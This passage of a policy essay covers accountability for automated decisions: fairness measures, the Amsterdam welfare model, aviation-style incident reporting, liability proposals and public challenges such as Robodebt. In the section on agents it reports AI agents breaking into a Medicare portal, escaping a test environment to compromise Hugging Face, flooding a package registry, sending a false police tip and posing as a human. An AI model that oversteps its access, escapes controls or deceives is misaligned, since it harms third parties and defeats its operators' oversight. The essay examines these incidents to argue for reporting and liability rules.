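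A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but this standard leaves out what happens to people who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a fixed penalty, the average penalty for these people differs between the two groups by the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In the benefits office, suppose every flag stops a payment and costs the claimant 900 dollars. People with correct claims then lose an average of 28 dollars if they were born in the country and 60 dollars if they were born abroad. If a flag brought extra help instead, the people the model missed would have the grievance, and the catch rate would matter more. The appropriate measure therefore depends partly on how the score is used, which the testing profession does not decide.

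A second objection is that a benefits manager has no mandate to settle a political question. This is a good reason to give the decision to the elected council, which would have to defend it to voters. Asking the public would inform the council but probably not produce a single answer. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants who focused on outcomes made 128 pairings of a personal characteristic with a fairness measure, and their preferences varied widely. They often chose measures that AI experts seem to use less, such as whether the result would change if the person belonged to another group.

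The justification may also become an excuse, because a vendor can calculate ten measures, publish the one its model passes and then write an argument for it. The council can make this harder by choosing the measure, and the largest gap it will accept, before anyone sees the results.

### Who answers for what the model predicts

Even a well-chosen fairness measure is little use if the model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, so a high score was an advantage. The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

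The software did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked only costs would have passed the software.

The hospital, however, wanted to find patients with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until this gap closed, the Black share of those automatically enrolled rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

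Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the failure to data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians, each of whom may have lacked knowledge that would have exposed it. This is plausible, but it does not tell a patient whom to ask. The manufacturer knowingly chose to predict cost. Its choice was not obviously careless, since cost was the industry's usual target and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The hospital knew which patients it wanted to reach and held their medical records, so it could have compared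 scores with illness. It is reasonable to expect the vendor to disclose and defend the target, and the buyer to show that the target fits its purpose. The clinicians are the least answerable, because they could not tell from a low score that the software had measured spending.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tested a version that used the same statistical technique but predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent.

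The errors recorded in the benefits model's training data may include harmless mistakes on an unfamiliar form. If people born abroad make more of these mistakes, the model will flag those people more often without saving the city money, even if half of its flags find an error.

### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to settle these questions in advance. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for identifying welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and to avoid another disaster like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The model was readable and used 15 features, which excluded gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, tested it for bias, completed impact assessments, consulted outsiders and later gave journalists the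 code.

Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, calculated how the first version treated applicants by several measures:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

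A larger share of the flags on Dutch citizens were wrong, but the model was harder on everyone else by every other measure in the table. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, reasoning that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear evenly.

Engineers then reweighted the training data so that actual errors by people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and those by Western nationals counted for more. The gap in the chosen measure nearly disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

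The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the project throughout. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the committee persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and members of the elected city council learned of the plan only in the month the pilot was due to start.

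In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. Chance may explain part of this. In a test of 800 men and 800 women, a model that treated both alike would still, about one time in ten, produce a gap at least as large as the one between wrongly flagging 14 percent of men and 17 percent of women. But the project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate.

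Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, refused to give his team the additional year or so of testing it wanted. In November 2023 he told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot," and later explained that he would have found a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The project had cost roughly 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The accountability process worked better than the model did. The city had stated its measure beforehand, the results could prove the city wrong, and a named politician had to defend them before a body that could criticise him. The public record is weaker. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the system as out of use but doesn't report what the pilot found. It still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process.

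### Whether to automate at all

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers. When the city tested their decisions during the project, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, therefore sees the cancellation as a choice of a different bias. Flores and colleagues make a similar argument about courts, where judges who use a flawed risk score might still be less biased than judges without one. Statistical approaches to fairness are good at such comparisons, provided that someone also measures the human process.

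Structural critics ask whether the office should make this decision by prediction at all. (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses "structural" differently, for networks and rankings in which one person's result depends on others'.) Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, consider it a warning sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the information the model could use. An algorithm would then hide the faults of a system that needs fundamental change. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought Smart Check could not be repaired, because it judged people by data about others' past behaviour. He also warned that balancing the model for one characteristic could leave bias against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

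People who depend on benefits may share these doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI for welfare decisions, and that they still fundamentally rejected its use.

This criticism is strongest when the office could prevent the mistakes in claims instead of predicting them. The hypothetical model wrongly flags 360 people a year to catch 360 wrong claims. If most of the wrong claims come from a confusing question about household income, rewriting the question could spare both the people who make mistakes and the people wrongly flagged. No fairness measure applied to the flags would reveal that option. The criticism is weaker when the only alternative is a caseworker following her hunches, because she is also predicting, and her error rates are less likely to be checked.

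De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. It would make mistakes too, and might find eligible people in some groups more easily than in others. But sending a resident a mistaken offer of help would do far less harm than investigating them by mistake.

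## Accountability and safety

After an accident, engineers want to know what failed so they can prevent it from happening again, while victims and prosecutors want to know who must answer for it. Both groups need evidence from the people involved, who may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

### Why people hide mistakes

Suppose a clerk at the benefits office discovers that she loaded last year's income limits into the software, so the model has been scoring some claims wrongly. If she admits it, she loses a 1,000-dollar bonus. If she says nothing, there is a one in ten chance that someone finds out and she loses the bonus anyway, so silence costs her 100 dollars on average. If she thinks only of the money, she stays silent and the model keeps scoring claims wrongly.

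The office could change her mind by cutting the penalty for an admitted mistake below $100 or raising the penalty for a hidden one above $10,000. More frequent checks alone would not be enough, because while the two penalties are equal, staying silent is cheaper unless discovery is certain.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament approved a system that let air traffic controllers report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. The increase suggests that controllers had left most incidents unreported, though it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

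The usual objection to forgiving reported mistakes is that people who face no penalty have less reason to be careful. If the office forgives every reported mistake, the clerk can load the limits without checking them and report the error later. This objection is more serious for companies than for clerks or pilots, because a company can calculate that a precaution costs more than the fines it would avoid, whereas a pilot who is careless risks his own life.

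### How aviation separates the two questions

Under the international rules for aviation investigations, investigators look only for ways to prevent future accidents, and leave blame and liability to separate proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. People who sue for damages may use the facts its staff collected but not the board's conclusions about the cause, so they have to prove fault themselves.

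US pilots can report less serious errors to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules and removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, unless the error was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident. This protection does not affect victims' claims. On international flights, an airline owes compensation up to a set limit for a passenger's death, even if the airline did nothing wrong.

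Aviation safety also depends on investigators who can get evidence without the airline's cooperation, for instance by recovering flight recorders from the wreckage. AI developers keep the equivalent records on their own servers. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends that California be able to compel AI developers to hand over records and give testimony after an incident. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

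### Stating expected behaviour in advance

Investigators can say that a system failed only if they know how it should have behaved. Cooper and colleagues therefore link accountability to robustness, which is whether a model behaves as expected under likely, unlikely, anomalous or hostile conditions. Developers have to define their expectations before they can test for robustness, and a court or council can later compare those written expectations with what happened.

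Suppose the vendor promises the benefits office a false flag rate of at most 5 percent. Over the year the model wrongly flags 360 of 9,400 correct claims, or 3.8 percent, so the vendor has kept its promise. If the vendor had promised at most 5 percent for each group, it would have broken that promise, because the rate for people born abroad was 6.7 percent. The model and the harm would be the same, but the council could question the vendor about a breach only under the stricter promise.

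Cooper and colleagues note that a claim of robustness describes what to expect but not when deviations are acceptable or what anyone must do about them. The claim may also fail when real conditions differ from its assumptions. If the office redesigns its form in March and the false flag rate rises to 9 percent, the vendor can reply that it tested the model on the old form. A better contract would specify which changes the claim covers and the false flag rate at which the office must switch the model off.

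A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. For the benefits model, the main claim might be that nobody with a correct claim goes without payment for more than a week. The office would have to support this with other claims, such as that caseworkers catch most wrong flags within two days and that appeals take less than five days. If a claimant then loses a month's income, the council can look for the supporting claim that was false and ask whoever signed it to explain.

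A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the danger. The review could still identify the companies and officials who had done the poor work.

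### Two drivers who looked away

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the public learned mainly from safety investigators what had failed. They found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

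No court decided how to divide the fault for the Tempe crash. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Her three years of probation were due to end in July 2026.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla.

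Tesla's share of the compensation came to about 43 million dollars. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to 243 million. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that such large awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about 172 million dollars in total.

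The drivers did much the same thing, but the legal proceedings differed. A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed an offence and, unlike a civil jury, cannot assign a third of the blame to a company that nobody has charged. The drivers' roles also differed. Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road for failures of an unfinished system, while McGee was a customer using a product on sale. Blaming the driver would be easier to defend in Vasquez's case than in McGee's if Uber had not made her job harder by leaving her alone in the car. The Florida jury did not make McGee a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because it also held the manufacturer at fault.

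### Agents that act without approval for each step

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as running searches, writing code and sending messages, before anyone looks at the result. If each step has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being something the operator would have forbidden, the chance of at least one such action over 200 steps is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. A person who had to approve all 200 steps would probably stop reading them carefully. The more important choices therefore come earlier, when someone decides what the agent may access and who will monitor it.

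Three incidents in 2026 involved agents run by OpenAI. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. In June, an agent broke into an Australian government health portal. In July, agents escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report the May incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the June incident.

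### The Medicare portal

The June incident is the best publicly documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

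| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

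OpenAI learned from a review of billions of past test and training runs what its agent had done. It then took 29 days to tell the agency, and wrote to an email address meant for tips from the public. A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have shortened those 29 days, but not the 54 days before OpenAI found out. The government added to the delay, as the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

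Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government also had to account for its own conduct, because a senator's request led a minister to release the emails to parliament on 23 November.

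The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of these penalised OpenAI, though Bovens would count the public criticism as a consequence. OpenAI also decided for itself when to answer.

### Naming the operator and reporting incidents

One proposal would require each agent to carry an identifier that links it to whoever runs it. In the attack on the volunteer software maintainer described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that the agent had used an invented human identity, so people could identify only the software. With an identifier, the maintainer would have had someone to complain to. But people who plan to misuse an agent can remove or fake its identifier, especially if the software is open source. Honest users may also have good reasons to stay anonymous, for example when researching an illness.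 A code that only a court or regulator could match to a name would reduce this privacy problem.

Mandatory incident reports would help when the victim hasn't noticed the harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two aims for such reports on high-risk systems: to warn authorities early about dangerous patterns, and to make providers accountable. Aviation keeps these aims apart because a company that expects its report to become evidence against it will probably write as little as it can, or decide that the incident did not qualify for reporting.

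Current rules leave plenty of room for that decision. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so breaking into a computer might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the July incident.

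California's law has similar gaps. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only after physical harm has occurred, and one of those covers only harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The Medicare breach probably falls outside all three. The institute would instead list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not anyone was harmed. It would also require developers to look for incidents, because developers who must report only the incidents they know about have an incentive not to look.

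Critics can fairly object that such a broad duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and that a detailed report could help attackers. Regulators could ask for short notices first, request full reports only for serious cases, and keep those reports confidential until the victim had fixed the weakness. The institute also suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report, as in aviation. That protection should depend on prompt reporting, or a company could wait for months and still claim it.

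The White House has asked for reports without passing a law. In October 2026, its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but such a warning doesn't define an incident or set a deadline.

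### Insurance and developer liability

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims could collect compensation even if the company responsible were small or bankrupt. It could also reward companies for taking care. If a company's agents have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million in harm, the insurer needs an annual premium of at least $100,000, and could charge less if the company restricted what the agents may do. Insurers base car premiums on millions of past accidents, but they have few comparable records for agents, so the one in 1,000 figure would be a guess. Insured companies may also take less care unless they bear part of each loss, and one disaster could cost more than any insurer can pay.

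Insurance pays only if someone is liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Stanciuc reports that legal experts have doubts. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself, and it is unclear under the law whether the model's developer or its user is to blame. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, but that "no one could be liable under current law." A victim might still sue for negligence, but would have to show what a careful company would have done.

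Several proposals would fill this gap in different ways:

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill** would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, in civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Developers would be liable if they had failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
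- **The CLAIM Act**, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.
- **A model state bill** by the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models, but only for catastrophic harm. It would also cancel contracts that make others cover the developer's costs.
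- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act's rule seems to fit the Medicare breach, since OpenAI had asked for research, not a break-in. The rule is harder to apply when the developer and the operator are different companies. Suppose the benefits office tells an agent to get a claimant's missing payslips by Friday "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into her employer's computer. The developer can argue that the instruction invited the break-in, and the office can argue that the model should have refused. A court would first have to decide whose intentions count.

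Under strict liability, a developer could have to pay for harm its customers cause, even if it was careful. This is easier to defend if the developer was best placed to prevent the harm. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the developer often was, because it trained the model and could test it before release. But an operator who gives an agent passwords it doesn't need also creates part of the risk, and would have little reason to stop if only developers were liable.

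Liability can also discourage reporting, because plaintiffs can use each report as evidence. Legislators could adapt the American rule on air accidents by letting courts use the recorded facts but not a company's own analysis of what went wrong. Full immunity would go too far. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which government evaluators could not block a model, and developers could release it if the evaluators missed a deadline. The institute treats liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, as the backstop for such a framework.

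European politicians are discussing similar questions, including who should answer for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a liability law to fill the gap left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The EU's new product liability rules would not settle a case like the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal and OpenAI had not put it on the market.

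The SAFE AI Act would supplement lawsuits with required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before internal use, which might have caught an agent like the one in the Medicare case. The draft has only one Republican sponsor so far. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the Act became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

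## Challenges by affected people and their consequences

People harmed by an automated decision often act before regulators or legislators do. When a claimant demands that the benefits office justify a stopped payment, she is contesting the decision and acting as a forum, even if no law gave her that role. Consequences usually follow only if a court, a newspaper or a politician takes up her case.

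### What people can challenge

Claimants could challenge the benefits office in three ways:

- **One decision:** a claimant proves that one of her late forms arrived on time, which puts her below the threshold. The office restores her payment and leaves the model alone.
- **The system:** a group of claimants argues that the model shouldn't add 15 points for moving house. They need figures from many claims, and they want a different formula.
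- **Its use at all:** residents argue that the city should not score claimants, however accurate the model is. Better test results would not answer them.

Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was of the first kind. Campaigners in the Argentine province of Salta went much further when they condemned a model that predicted teenage pregnancy, saying it profiled poor and indigenous girls. Some critics would allow software only under certain conditions. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the campaign group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that governments should use only interpretable, explainable and auditable systems for important decisions, and that many popular kinds of AI do not meet these requirements.

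### A study of 43 disputes

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and colleagues examined how such disputes unfold. Their search of a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit" returned 296 results. They also drew on news reports and two earlier studies, with 40 and 48 cases. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. From these they selected 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable target, stopping when new cases revealed nothing new.

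One researcher coded every case and wrote a timeline for each. Two others each independently coded half of the cases. The coders disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and settled the disagreements by discussion.

Pi and colleagues found four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually complain or sue after a loss. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a wider population when the harm is spread thinly. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees sometimes act before any harm occurs, as Google's staff did over a Pentagon contract in 2018. Regulators, the fourth kind, fit less well because they can often issue orders, but the researchers include them because gaps in the law and national borders can limit their power. For example, European authorities fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but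 it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

Institutions responded in six ways, often using several at once. The counts below come from the codes in the study's list of cases.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the algorithm | 20 | Britain's prime minister called the 2020 exam grading system "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret |
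| Deny responsibility | 15 | Workday said that employers made the hiring decisions |
| Deny or play down the harm | 15 | The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report that a car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict who may challenge, or where | 9 | Arkansas said that people losing home care had to finish its own appeals before suing |
| Concede a little, or delay | 5 or 6 | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse workers while it appealed a fine |

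Five factors shaped the outcomes:

- **Traceable harm:** individuals more often obtained a remedy when they could document a concrete harm and link it to an organisation's decision.
- **Coalitions and publicity:** allies and news coverage raised the cost of ignoring a complaint.
- **The cost of giving way:** institutions changed course faster when they had a workable alternative.
- **Enforcement:** a ruling achieved little if nobody could make the loser comply.
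- **Framing:** challengers who linked single incidents to a wider pattern had a better chance of changing the system.

Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. A large coalition still needs a court or regulator that can enforce a result. Traceable harm matters most early in a dispute, and enforcement after a victory.

The study describes institutions' tactics well but cannot show how often challenges succeed, because its sample includes only disputes that reached the news, a court or a regulator, and not, for example, claimants who gave up after one unanswered letter. The researchers also derived the five factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain, so the factors would have to be tested on new disputes. A few codes are also doubtful. For example, the list counts a wage dispute at McDonald's as ending in compensation within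 a year, while the accompanying summary describes the proceedings as ongoing.

### Fourteen years in Idaho

The longest dispute in the study, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, concerns a formula that anyone could have followed. Idaho pays for home and community care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. An assessor records each person's needs, and software sets a yearly budget by adding or subtracting a sum for each answer. For one plaintiff, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then adjusted for her other needs.

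In 2011 the state cut many budgets, by as much as 42 percent, according to the complaint that Courthouse News Service quotes. When residents asked how it had set the new figures, officials said the formula was a trade secret. The Associated Press (2016) reports that officials later offered to share it with 12 residents if they promised to keep it confidential, but the residents refused. The suit began in January 2012, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the residents.

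The plaintiffs could not show that a secret formula was wrong, so they relied on due process. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a state takes away someone's property, including benefits the person already receives. Someone who doesn't know why her budget fell cannot prepare an appeal, so the state's secrecy supported the plaintiffs' claim. The court blocked the cuts, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2015.

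Once the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine the tool, they found serious faults, which Judge Lynn Winmill set out in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016):

- The state began with 3,512 records, but its software could use only 733 of them to build the tool. One faulty record gave a budget of $24 million.
- Officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little, but they had never checked how many.
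- Human reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered, until the state abolished that review. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask, so this is not the tool's error rate.

Appeals could not make up for these faults. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. Hearing officers would not let participants use the assessment booklet as evidence because a publisher held the copyright. Winmill ruled that both the appeals process and the tool's unreliability violated due process.

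In January 2017 he approved a settlement that required a new tool, with a target date of 2019. The state missed that date and then the court's deadline of June 2022. It had chosen another assessment whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the court found this secrecy unconstitutional too. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

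In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in contempt of court for delaying the new tool on its own authority. As a penalty, he ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the state had gambled on a secret tool, because their own lawyers had sat on the group that evaluated it and nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual. He also wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising the reform of whole departments. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) records that the department has had to go "back to square one".

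Pi and colleagues classify the tool as abandoned, but the state was still using it in 2025. The plaintiffs have still made important gains. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, the state pays trained helpers for appeals, and until the new method is ready, every participant keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

### Why the A-level dispute ended within days

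In 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. An algorithm set pupils' grades and lowered nearly 40 percent of the grades teachers had proposed, with state schools hit hardest. After protests and threats of legal action, the government restored the teachers' grades within days. Senior officials resigned, and parliament held an inquiry.

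All pupils received their results at the same time and could compare them, and they knew which public bodies were responsible. Universities were already filling places, so each day of delay made the harm worse. Above all, the government had an alternative, because teachers had already submitted grades for the pupils. By using those grades, the government gave up the algorithm's aim of keeping results in line with earlier years, but it didn't need a new system.

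Idaho also had a quick alternative, people's earlier budgets, which the court restored early on. The replacement has taken much longer. Britain could expect exams to return, whereas Idaho has to set thousands of budgets every year and needs a lasting method. The A-level case is therefore a good guide to how fast an institution can undo a set of decisions, but a poor guide to how fast it can build a better system.

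### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits. Its risk model treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. Ministers and officials had to answer to a parliamentary inquiry, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, though he returned to lead the next government. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, which moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

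The government has since acknowledged an "unprecedented injustice" and repeats the phrase in a letter to the senate, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026). Officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by the end of 2025, according to papers of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

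By then the state had paid over €1.7 billion, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. About 60 percent of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000, and the average was about €40,400, which implies roughly 42,000 parents were paid. The fixed minimum spared many parents from proving each loss, but the government was also asked how often it exceeded the actual damage.

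### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the calculation gave them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden income while unemployed. The government then demanded repayment and often left the person to prove the debt was wrong.

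Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most refunds came in late 2020, and a first class action led to payments of about 112 million Australian dollars in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains that officials calculated these payments much like interest on the money people had repaid.

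A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, then questioned ministers and officials. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism", as LSJ's *Historic $475m Robodebt settlement to compensate victims for crude and cruel scheme* reports. It also revealed that officials had tried to mislead earlier investigations, which gave the claimants' lawyers grounds to reopen the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

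The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Curtis's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* reports that the anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions. It later reversed that decision and published its findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it prepared the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

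The commission cleared the other four, among them Scott Morrison, who initiated the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

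The two countries held different people to account. Dutch ministers gave up office, at least briefly, while Australia identified individual officials and what they had done. Neither country has convicted anyone over its scheme. Dutch victims received far more per person, though the harms and forms of repayment differed too much to compare the amounts directly.

### What each remedy repairs

Reversing a decision is usually the fastest remedy. It gives the claimant her income back but does not help people who did not appeal, unless the office looks for similar cases. Compensation can cover late rent charges and distress, but it often comes years later. It also seems less common than abandonment of the system. Pi and colleagues record compensation in six of their 43 cases and abandonment in 16.

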